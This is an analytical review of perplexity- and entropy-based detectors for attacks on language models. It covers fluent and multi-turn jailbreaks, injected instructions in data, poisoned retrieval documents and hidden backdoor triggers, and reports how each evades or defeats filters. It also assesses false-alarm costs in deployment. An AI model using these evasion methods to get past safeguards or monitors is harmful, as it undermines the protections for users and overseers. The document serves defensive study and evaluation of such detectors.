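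A fictional frame doesn't help an uncertainty-based detector, since models train on plenty of fiction and dialogue. A long frame also repeats names and formats, which probably makes its later tokens easier to predict.

Splitting the request over several turns leaves even fewer signs of an attack. In an example from Pratap and colleagues, the conversation opens by asking what nitric acid is used for. Each later message follows naturally from the ones before it, so a model that scores it in context can easily predict it. The purpose becomes clear only from the messages together.

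### An audit with predictions made in advance

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences against 100 public jailbreak prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all running on one workstation. For each defence, they wrote down the condition it relies on and asked whether a fluent jailbreak could meet that condition. They then predicted the results they would see if it could not, and compared the prediction with the data. They say they fixed the predictions before looking at the results.

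This is more informative to a defender than a low detection rate would be, because a defence can also fail for reasons unrelated to its main assumption. The table lists four of the six defences. With no defence, 13.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Assumption | Prediction if the assumption fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are less probable than ordinary text | Almost no flags at any threshold | No flags in 3,000 records |
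| Erase-and-Check, which deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains | The attack sits in a short suffix | Success does not depend on how much text it deletes | 13.2% of attacks succeeded at all three depths |
| SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in ten copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote | Small changes break the attack | Results no better than with no defence | 15.2% of attacks succeeded |
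| Sequential monitor, which adds up evidence of harm over a conversation | Harmful turns look more harmful than harmless ones | Few alarms, or late ones | Alarms in 12% of successful attacks |

Erase-and-Check's result supports the idea that these attacks have no removable part. At its greatest depth, the method deleted half of each prompt, about 198 tokens on average, and the success rate stayed the same.

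Of the 3,000 records for the perplexity filter, 346 were successful jailbreaks, and all of them passed the filter. The published success rates imply that 260 of the 346 came from Granite 4.1, an IBM model that complied with 56 of the 100 prompts when it had no defence. With no defence, four of the other models refused every prompt.

Zero flags in 3,000 records is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the records cover only 100 prompts, each repeated for every combination of six models and five thresholds. The detector also differed from the filters in earlier tests. It applied a token-ratio rule to ten-token windows, with thresholds from 2 to 10, whereas Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of whole prompts and found that a threshold of about 1,000 worked best.

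The test included no optimised suffixes, so it doesn't show that this detector could catch anything. A faulty one would also have flagged nothing. Pratap and colleagues say that the attacks had lower perplexity than the average benign prompt, but they publish no perplexity values for either group. Their definition of a semantic jailbreak, the kind they set out to study, requires perplexity in the ordinary range, so a perplexity filter will miss any prompt that fits it. Perplexity values would have shown directly whether real jailbreaks fit the definition. Their conclusion is still credible, because the classifier from Alon and Kamfonas also missed every hand-written jailbreak in its test set.

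A filter that flags nothing should not change the attack's success rate, yet on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the rate fell from 24 per cent with no defence to 11 per cent with the filter. On Gemma 4 it rose from 0 to 5 per cent. The audit mentions 803 records that a token-ratio heuristic filtered although no score exceeded the threshold. If the heuristic blocked some of the attack prompts, that might explain the fall on Phi-4, but not the rise on Gemma. Some of the difference is probably random variation in the models' replies, so gaps of a few percentage points between defences in this audit mean little.

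The models did much worse when Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four turns. Jailbreaks succeeded in 42 per cent of 6,000 conversations. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single-message attacks but was jailbroken in 76 per cent of its four-turn conversations.

The sequential monitor uses the same cumulative sum as CPD Online, but it scores each turn for harmfulness instead of each token for entropy. It raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12 per cent) and in 15 per cent of the other conversations. The other conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so the 15 per cent is not a false positive rate in the usual sense. But alarms were no more common when the attack worked. A running sum can pick up weak evidence only if the evidence leans in one direction, and a series of individually harmless questions adds nothing to the sum.

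This result depends on how Pratap and colleagues built the monitor. The original design did not specify how to combine the scores, so they chose the cumulative sum. The original developers had reported a 93 per cent success rate for the defence on their own benchmark, where the separate steps of an attack looked more suspicious.

### Automated attacks become fluent

In 2023, a perplexity filter at least seemed to work against program-generated attacks. Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for suffixes that are fluent as well as likely to make the model comply. On 100 harmful requests, the attack weakened quickly as the search gave fluency more weight, until it did worse than sending the request with no suffix. At the strongest fluency setting that still had any effect, 20-token suffixes worked about as well as no suffix. Shorter suffixes remained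 more effective, so the filter did not completely defeat this attacker.

Jain and colleagues contrasted this with image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust each pixel by tiny amounts and usually meets both goals easily. A text search has to swap whole tokens, which gives it much less room to adjust the prompt. They attributed the result to the weakness of the search methods then available and warned that it might change rapidly.

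Attack prompts became readable with programs such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) ran four attack programs against Llama 3.1 8B, scored all the resulting prompts with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and discarded the fifth with the highest perplexity. The published counts imply that 827 of the 832 discarded prompts came from GCG. AutoDAN and its successor AutoDAN-Turbo lost two prompts each, and the paper's own attack lost one. About 40 per cent of the remaining prompts from these three fluent programs succeeded, compared with 29 per cent of those from GCG.

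The experiment had no benign prompts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a filter would raise if it caught the fluent attacks. But it shows that a detector can score well on a mixture of attacks just by recognising GCG's gibberish. For this reason, Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the perplexity of the benign prompts to that of the fluent attacks in their benchmark.

### Fluency as a limit on the attacker

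Researchers compare attacks by agreeing on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. For image classifiers, the attacker may usually change each pixel only slightly, so the picture still looks the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a model should never produce certain content whatever the prompt says, so any text counts as a possible attack. Harmful content also has no formal definition, and researchers often ask another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues think these gaps make it very hard to tell whether defences are improving.

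Boreiko and colleagues propose fluency as the missing limit. An attack counts under their threat model only if it gets past a filter based on pairs of neighbouring tokens:

p(b | a) = count(a followed by b) ÷ count(a)

If "New" occurs a million times in the text collection and "York" follows it 300,000 times, then "York" has a probability of 0.3 after "New" and a surprisal of 1.2 nats. A word that follows "New" ten times has a probability of 0.00001 and a surprisal of 11.5 nats. The filter averages surprisal over eight tokens.

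Because the counts come from a fixed text collection, every attack faces the same limit, whichever model it targets. A filter that relies on each target's own probabilities, like the one from Jain and colleagues, lacks this advantage. A researcher can also look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection. However, the count-based filter considers only neighbouring tokens, so a string of common pairs can pass even if the sentence makes no sense. It also does little to restrict hand-written role-plays, which consist mostly of common pairs.

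The filter caught all the ordinary GCG suffixes that Boreiko and colleagues tried, but many of the attacks they adapted to stay within its limit still succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded less often than the originals on every safety-tuned model, given the same amount of computation.

A filter's near-perfect result against old suffixes is a poor estimate of how it would do against an attacker who knows about the filter. The threat model also doesn't settle how to decide whether a reply is harmful. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a judge that could recognise jailbreaks perfectly would already be a solution to the jailbreak problem.

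### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying a request?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) tested an assumption many researchers have made, that noticing something wrong with an input is easier than processing it correctly. It examined adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A robust classifier gives the right label to every altered version within some distance of the original. A detector's job looks easier because it may also reject the altered version.

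Tramèr proves that a detector that works for all changes up to a distance ε yields a classifier that works for all changes up to ε/2. The classifier receives an input that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the input for another input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

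The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The label is also right, because the input found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label.

The search would take far too long for anyone to build a working classifier with this method. But Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited by a shortage of data, not of computing power, and the method needs no extra data. A very good detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification.

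He applied this test to 14 published image detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector's results implied 75 per cent accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30 per cent. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to them, and later attacks completely broke many of the 14.

The proof works with any true distance, meaning one where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of tokens that someone inserts, deletes or replaces is a true distance, so the theorem formally applies to text. But it helps little with role-plays, because it is useful only if small changes leave the right label the same. Replacing "soap" with "explosives" changes one word and reverses the right decision, while a long role-play can add hundreds of tokens without changing the underlying request. Similarity of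 meaning would be a better measure, but nobody has a precise one. Tramèr mentions a similar obstacle for attacks that cover one patch of an image, because the size of a patch is not a true distance.

A role-play jailbreak and a harmless story can be identical except for the one sentence that states what the user wants. To flag the jailbreak and pass the story, a detector has to judge whether the request is harmful, which is the same judgement safety training tries to teach the model. If a simple average of surprisals seemed to do this reliably, the most likely explanation would be that the test set was easy.

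*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model cannot tell from the harmless ones. The harmful instructions are hidden in time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that a sender can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. Perplexity calculated by a small separate model is one such filter, so it would fail too.

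The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They show that some models have no efficient prompt filter, but they don't show that this is true of today's chatbots. The theorem also covers only filters that run much faster than the model and work from outside it, so it doesn't rule out detectors that use the model's full computation, such as those that read its inner layers.

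### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that a filter is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if an attacker with unlimited resources could beat it. Jain and colleagues estimate that attacks like GCG need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, and their tests allowed an attacker 513,000 model evaluations. They propose assuming a limit on the attacker's computation instead of on how much the attacker can change the input.

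They also argue that attackers of commercial systems usually can't see the filter or its settings. They give the example of Apple's Face ID, which owes much of its security to secret parameters. Results from Boreiko and colleagues give some support to the argument that a fluency limit makes attacks need more computation, since attacks that stayed within the limit achieved less with the same computation.

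Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give less weight to whether a defence makes attacks require more computation. They tested 12 recent defences with attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could overcome in 24 hours does not provide real security.

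The computation an attack takes also matters only to attackers who run a search. Anyone can copy a jailbreak from Reddit, and a perplexity filter would not stop it. The filter may therefore lead attackers to switch from suffixes to stories without greatly reducing the number of attackers. Keeping the filter secret doesn't protect the model's own probabilities either. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that someone who can fine-tune a model can plant a trigger that changes its uncertainty without changing its top answer.

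Rando and colleagues discuss the view that layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough if together they make failure unlikely. They accept that such systems have clearly protected users, and that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones. But they see hardly any progress against the worst attacks, as distinct from the average ones. A filter that takes little compute and stops crude automated attacks makes sense where an occasional harmful reply does limited damage. But if a single success could be disastrous, the fluent attacks that get through matter more than the gibberish the filter blocks.

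## Does the signal reveal injected instructions, poisoned documents or hidden triggers?

Attackers can also manipulate a model without typing into its chat window. They can hide an instruction in an email that an assistant will summarise, add a false article to a collection that a chatbot searches, or tamper with a model's training so that a secret word changes its behaviour. Researchers built most perplexity and entropy detectors for text that the user types. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, for instance, tested CPD Online only on suffixes in the user's message and left injected content to future work.

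### Instructions hidden in data

In an early benchmark, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), Liu, Jia and colleagues gave models a task, such as deciding whether a text message was spam, and hid an instruction for a different task in the input. Each of seven tasks served as both the original and the injected task. The strongest attack combined a fake answer to the original task, an order to ignore earlier instructions and the new task. Across ten models, replies to this attack scored an average of 0.78 out of 1 for agreement with the model's replies when given the injected task directly.

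GPT-4, the main target, did not provide the probabilities of its input, so Liu and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama 2 13B. For each task they took 100 clean texts, chose a threshold that flagged at most 1 per cent of them, and tested that threshold on other texts.

| Original task | Attacks missed, whole text | Attacks missed, windowed | Clean texts flagged, whole text | Clean texts flagged, windowed |
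|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate sentences | 77% | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 83% | 57% | 1% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 97% | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Sentiment analysis | 100% | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Grammar correction | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Hate speech detection | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| Spam detection | 100% | 99% | 2% | 2% |

The filters did least badly on the top three tasks, whose texts are mostly news and other edited prose. The other four use film reviews, learners' sentences, tweets and text messages, which are often hard to predict even without an injected instruction. Keeping false alarms on such texts near 1 per cent probably requires a threshold so high that a well-written injected instruction never reaches it.

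The same benchmark included a test that does not use probabilities. The model is told to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, the text probably contained an instruction that the model followed instead. The test missed 0 to 12 per cent of the combined attacks and raised no false alarms except on the hate speech data, where the rate was 7 per cent. It was less reliable against simpler injections, missing up to 86 per cent of them when the original task was grammar correction.

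Liu and colleagues say that the perplexity filters failed because a text with an instruction in it is still well written. Suppose a 200-token email has an average surprisal of 3 nats, and an attacker adds a polite 12-token request to forward it. The first token of the request might have a surprisal of 8 nats because the subject changes, while the other 11 average 2.5 because emails often contain requests and the model was trained on many of them. The request then averages 2.96 nats, slightly less than the text around it. Even a ten-token window that starts where the request does averages only 3.05 nats. The probabilities don't show whether the author had the right to make the request.

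Injected text is easier to detect if the attacker has optimised it token by token. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) hid instructions in the descriptions that an agent reads when it chooses a software tool. Perplexity filters, especially the windowed one, were better at detecting the version of the attack that swaps single tokens than the version that rewrites whole sentences. The paper's explanation is that swapping tokens can make a description hard to read, while rewriting sentences keeps it fluent.

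### Poisoned documents

Many chatbots answer questions with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted five false passages for each target question. Each passage had one part that made the search software find it and another, written by GPT-4, that supported a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, the model gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time.

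A perplexity threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones. In the simpler version of the attack, both parts of a passage are ordinary prose. The version that optimises the first part against the search software was only slightly easier to detect.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) measured the overlap in perplexity between planted and clean text in systems that turn their documents into a network of linked facts before searching them. The AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, for planted text written by GPT-4o, and 0.68 for text written by a Llama model. Catching 80 per cent of the Llama text would have meant flagging 60 per cent of the clean text. Both papers name OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model that calculated perplexity, but it is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and assigns them no probabilities. It is therefore unclear which model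 they used, which makes the figures harder to compare with others.

In other studies, planted text scored far above or well below clean text, depending on how the attacker wrote it. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) used an automated search to produce "blocker" documents, which stop a system from answering a question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) planted documents that carry injected instructions. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used an evolutionary search to produce coherent documents that spoil answers without causing an explicit refusal.

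| Study | Source of the texts | Scoring model | Average perplexity, clean | Average perplexity, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Against the RAG* | Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 290.6 |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* | Financial questions (FiQA) | GPT-2 | 46.6 | 154.1 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | 29.0 | 12.2 |

A filter would catch the blocker documents easily. It could not rely on the gap in the middle row, because the researchers made a simple change to the planted text that lowered its perplexity below that of clean text while keeping its meaning and its place in the search results.

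In the last row, the planted documents cluster around a perplexity of 12, with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 101.1 for the clean ones. Flagging documents with a perplexity near 12 would probably catch many clean documents too. The clean average is 29, but the wide spread means that a few very odd documents pull it up and most score lower. *Machine Against the RAG* scored clean documents from the same source with the same model and got an average of 15.9. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that on financial texts, a rule against low perplexity would remove the most reliable passages.

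*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a perplexity filter based on Llama 2 against 13 attacks. On Natural Questions, the filter lowered no attack's success rate by more than two percentage points. Attacks with passages from *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the filter and 62 per cent without it. The filter flagged no clean passages, but it missed 94 to 100 per cent of the *PoisonedRAG* passages and of the passages with injected instructions. It also missed 81 per cent of the documents from an optimised jamming attack, the kind that *Machine Against the RAG* found easy to separate.

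The benchmark paper attributes these failures to the variety of documents in a large collection, which makes it hard to set one threshold for all of them. The Natural Questions collection has 2.7 million passages. If an attacker planted five passages for each of 100 questions, a filter with a 1 per cent false positive rate would remove about 27,000 clean passages to catch at most 500 planted ones. A defence called TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved passages and has the model check them against its own knowledge, cut the success rate of every attack to 6 per cent or less. It also made the system less accurate than it was without an attack, often by more than 20 per cent.

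*Someone Hid It* (2026) altered single documents in collections of about 50,000. This raised the perplexity of every altered document, but most still scored below the 100 most perplexing originals, and none scored above the highest. The paper concludes that perplexity detection does not work against its attack. That is a little too strong, because a filter that removes 100 of 50,000 documents has a false positive rate of only 0.2 per cent, and a stricter one might have caught more. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) compared older and newer attacks on a collection of similar questions. Perplexity easily detected the disorganised text produced by HotFlip, an older method that swaps words one at a time, but barely distinguished the newer method's output from real documents.

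*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes comparing the perplexity of different chunks of the same text, because a poisoned text often has an awkward part and a fluent part. The method samples texts from the collection to find the normal range of differences between chunks, and treats a text as poisoned if its difference falls outside that range. At one suggested setting, at most 2.5 per cent of benign texts should fall outside it. If the halves of a planted text have perplexities of 400 and 25, the difference is obvious even when the whole text looks normal. If they have perplexities of 30 and 25, as they might when one language model writes both halves, the test would miss the text.

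### Removing one word at a time

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is a word or phrase that an attacker has trained a model to react to. The attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed finding such words by deleting each word of a sentence in turn and measuring how far the perplexity falls:

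suspicion(wᵢ) = perplexity(sentence) − perplexity(sentence without wᵢ)

ONION, a method by Qi and colleagues, uses GPT-2 to score each word by how much more predictable the sentence becomes when that word is deleted. It removes every word that scores above a threshold before the sentence reaches the model. Qi and colleagues set the threshold using clean examples. In one of their examples, "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger "cf" scores high because deleting it makes the sentence much more predictable.

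The ONION paper tested a defence that deletes suspected trigger words. It used five attacks on two older kinds of language model, BiLSTM and BERT, which sorted film reviews, tweets and news articles into categories. ONION reduced attack success by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. In film reviews with rare-word triggers, it removed 76 per cent of the trigger words, but 44 per cent of the words it removed were normal ones. Deleting normal words did little harm because the reviews usually didn't need them. The attack always worked when the trigger stayed, and worked 18 per cent of the time when ONION removed it.

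In one published example, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a review. In another, the word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review that praised a film for its "soccer action", so no threshold would remove "mb" and keep "soccer".

ONION works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence. According to averages calculated from the published results for the nine combinations of model and data, fixed-sentence attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time without a defence and about 62 per cent with ONION. Removing one word from a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical, which raises the perplexity and gives the word a negative score. Qi and colleagues also say that ONION struggles against triggers that fit the context, replace words with synonyms or consist of a particular sentence structure.

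### One test for several kinds of attack

Injected instructions, hidden triggers and adversarial additions all depend on a few words that change what the model does. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this idea by measuring how much the model's predictions depend on particular words, rather than how surprising those words are.

The model first writes its reply, and the software makes many copies of the prompt, each with a few random words masked. A 100-word prompt gets 200 copies with about four masked words each. The model then processes the same reply after every masked prompt, and the software measures how far its raw token scores (its logits) have moved from the originals:

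shift of copy i = average over the reply's tokens of ( σ(scores after copy i) − σ(scores after the original) )²

Here σ maps each score into the range from 0 to 1. The software standardises the shifts across all the copies and takes the highest as the prompt's suspicion score. If masking one group of words changes the predictions far more than masking any other group, those words may be a trigger. The shift, which Lin and colleagues call an uncertainty score, measures a change in predictions, and a model can be quite certain both before and after the change.

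For comparison, they used ONION's highest word score as a perplexity detector. The table gives AUROCs, counting only attacks that succeeded.

| Manipulation | Perplexity (ONION's score) | UniGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions and jailbreaks, five collections | 0.19–0.33 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Hidden trigger "cf" | 0.58–0.71 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Hidden trigger "I watched 3D movies" | 0.29–0.41 | 0.96–1.00 |
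| Misleading tag, such as "#Disappointed" after a positive review | 0.53–0.63 | 0.75–0.81 |

UniGuardian did better everywhere, but the perplexity results far below 0.5 suggest that length affects the comparison. Suppose a 30-token prompt averages 4 nats of surprisal per token and contains one odd word at 12 nats. If deleting the word leaves the other surprisals unchanged, the perplexity drops from 54.6 to 41.4, which gives the word a score of 13.2. If an attacker appends a fluent 20-token instruction at 2 nats per token, the same word scores only 4.0, because the average now covers more text. Injected prompts would then get lower scores than clean ones. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would change the top row's range to 0.67–0.81, not far behind UniGuardian.

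Length could also help UniGuardian, because it makes two masked copies for every word and uses the highest score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 60 scores would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 200 about 2.7. Length cannot explain the results for "cf", which adds a single word, but it may explain part of the results for injected instructions.

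In a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues told models to refuse any school maths problem that contained "cf". ONION and UniGuardian both reached an AUROC of 0.93 on an 8-billion-parameter model, but on a 70-billion-parameter model UniGuardian reached 0.96 and ONION 0.83. ONION did much better here than on reviews and text messages, probably because maths problems contain few other odd words.

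UniGuardian was weaker against requests that another program had reworded throughout. Its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.47 for perplexity and 0.81 for asking a language model whether the prompt should be allowed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that large rewrites weaken the signal, because there may be no small group of words whose removal changes the reply. Masking a word that a harmless task depends on can also shift the predictions sharply and cause a false alarm.

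### When someone changes the model's own words

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) alters a model's own output as the model writes it. The benchmark asks 19 open models 100 simple factual questions. Each time a model writes "the", the software secretly replaces it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continues from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials, which paired every question with each of 101 replacements.

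Cetoli measured the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each swapped word, excluding the word itself, and subtracted the average for an untouched answer to the same question. Surprisal was higher after the swap in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, and entropy rose as well, by 0.16 to 0.92 nats. A jury of three of the 19 models then judged whether each reply showed any sign that the model had noticed the swap.

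| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Replies that remark on an odd word | Replies that say a word was replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% |

Across the models, between 1 and 46 per cent of replies remarked on the odd word, and fewer than 0.1 per cent mentioned a substitution. A large rise in surprisal did not make a remark more likely. Most replies became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the word, and those that explained it usually gave an innocent cause. One Qwen model, asked how many letters the English alphabet has, attributed the word "doormat" to a typing error by the user. Asking a model whether someone has tampered with its text may therefore be a poor test, even when its probabilities have changed.

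Cetoli reports the rise in surprisal as an average over thousands of trials and doesn't say how often it would identify a single altered reply, so it is not yet a detector. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. Each measurement starts right after the position of "the", where the next token is often a noun and naturally hard to predict, but the baseline is the average over the whole untouched answer. Part of the rise could therefore appear without any tampering. Cetoli notes that a more thorough design would continue the unaltered text for eight tokens at each swap, but chose the simpler baseline because it is faster and works the same way for every model.

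## What would such a detector cost and get wrong in use?

Many tests of these detectors use about as many attacks as harmless prompts. On a public chatbot, nearly all messages are harmless, so a detector with a modest false positive rate can flag far more harmless messages than attacks.

### The effect of rarity

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = (recall × share of attacks) ÷ (recall × share of attacks + false positive rate × share of benign prompts)

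The table shows this for 100,000 prompts and a detector that catches 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of benign prompts.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 5,000 | 89% |
| 4.2% | 3,360 | 9,580 | 26% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |

Half of this detector's flags would be right if its false positive rate were about 3.5 per cent in the second row, 0.8 per cent in the third and 0.08 per cent in the last.

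AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one attack with one benign prompt at a time, so it is the same in all four rows. It also gives very little weight to the thresholds that matter when attacks are rare. False positive rates below 0.08 per cent cover only 0.08 per cent of the curve's horizontal axis, so a detector could catch no attacks in that range and still have an AUROC above 0.999.

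Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the 4.2 per cent figure for their deployment test to resemble the logs of real chatbots, in which roughly 3 to 10 per cent of inputs are toxic or unsafe. That range includes openly harmful requests and abuse, so the share of prompts with an optimised suffix is probably much lower.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers a more careful check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this by pairing CPD Online, their running sum of entropy, with two versions of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. Only prompts whose CPD Online score reached a threshold went to the guard model, and the rest were treated as benign. The guard model took about half a second per prompt on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

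The test had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. Some of the attack suffixes were optimised to fool Llama Guard as well as the main model.

| Guard | First check | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 1 | Whole-prompt perplexity | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 1 | Windowed perplexity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
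| Llama Guard 1 | CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Whole-prompt perplexity | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

With the first version of Llama Guard, CPD Online avoided 7,301 guard calls, which would have taken a little over an hour of the 2.6 hours needed to check every prompt. The published precision and recall imply that skipping these calls removed about 45 of the guard's false alarms but also missed about 20 attacks the guard would have caught. F1 held steady because these two effects roughly cancelled out.

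The rule Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested flags a prompt only if the guard judges it unsafe, so an attack that fools the guard gets through however high its entropy score. This contradicts their conclusion that gating also extends coverage to attacks that target both the main model and the guard.

The savings of 42 and 34 per cent are also the most favourable figures, because the reported threshold is the one that saved the most calls among those that tied for the best F1 when rounded to two decimal places. At the threshold with the highest exact F1, the savings were 22 and 17 per cent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't describe using separate data to choose the threshold, so a company that set its threshold in advance might do worse.

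The choice of benign prompts may have helped CPD Online too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose prompts with about three times the perplexity of fluent attacks, which makes perplexity nearly useless as a first check. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, CPD Online flagged 29 per cent of benign prompts when their perplexity matched that of the attacks and 18 per cent when it was three times as high. It caught 84 per cent of the attacks in both cases.

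A perfect first check would have avoided 95.8 per cent of the guard calls. CPD Online sent more than half of the benign prompts to the guard, because a threshold that sent fewer would have missed more attacks.

### Thresholds that stop fitting

The threshold depends on the scoring model's scale, so replacing the model with a newer version means choosing the threshold again.

Editing the system prompt can also change CPD Online's false positive rate. Suppose the entropies in a system prompt have a median of 1.5 and a spread of 0.74, and a user's message has a steady entropy of 2.3. Each token then adds about 1.08 to the running sum, which reaches the alarm threshold of 43.9 after 41 tokens. If the edited prompt has a median of 1.2 and a spread of 0.5, each token adds 2.2 and the alarm comes after 20 tokens. The edit could also change the entropy of the user's message, so the new false positive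 rate would have to be measured.

The benign prompts used to set the threshold can also stop representing a chatbot's users, for example when it opens in a new country or becomes popular with programmers. This kind of mismatch is why the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on tidy written instructions raised too many false alarms on real users' messages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues list such shifts among the limits of their method. Their tests with unusual benign prompts don't measure how much a shift would worsen detection with a fixed threshold, because they chose a new threshold for each set of prompts.

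One recommendation is to recalibrate the detector periodically and check its false positive rates separately for each language and subject. Another is to use thresholds that adjust automatically to benign traffic. The system would then need a way to tell which traffic is benign, and an attacker might be able to raise the threshold by sending many strange but harmless messages.

### The perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails

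NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks that use perplexity, which is calculated with GPT-2 Large, an older and relatively small model.

One check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, whereas a normal perplexity filter flags unpredictable text. At a perplexity of 25, a prompt of length 3,000 scores 120 and is flagged, while one of length 300 scores 12 and is not. This check could catch some of the long role-plays that pass ordinary filters.

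The default threshold is the mean score of a collection of jailbreaks. A few very high scores pull that mean far above the median of 47.32, so most of the jailbreaks score below it. NVIDIA reports that the check catches 31.19 per cent of jailbreaks and flags 7.44 per cent of other prompts. If 1 per cent of prompts were jailbreaks, about one in 25 flagged prompts would be a jailbreak. No threshold could separate the groups completely, because the highest score among the other prompts (3,418.62) was above the highest among the jailbreaks (1,380.53).

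The other check applies to inputs of more than 20 words. It calculates the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the input if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA generated 50 prompts with GCG attacks and set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among them. The check catches 49 of the 50 because the threshold was chosen using those same prompts, so this figure does not predict how well it would detect new attacks.

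The check's false positive rate of 0.04 per cent is more useful. Even if only one prompt in 1,000 contained a GCG suffix, about 70 per cent of the prompts it flagged would contain one, provided it caught new suffixes as reliably as the original 50. The check achieves this by targeting a narrow kind of suffix, so it would miss a fluent one with a perplexity of 50.

### Who gets the false alarms

NVIDIA says both checks are intended only for English and will raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. Its staff looked at the false positives of the length-based check and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. Developers who paste long instructions into a chatbot might therefore trigger that check often.

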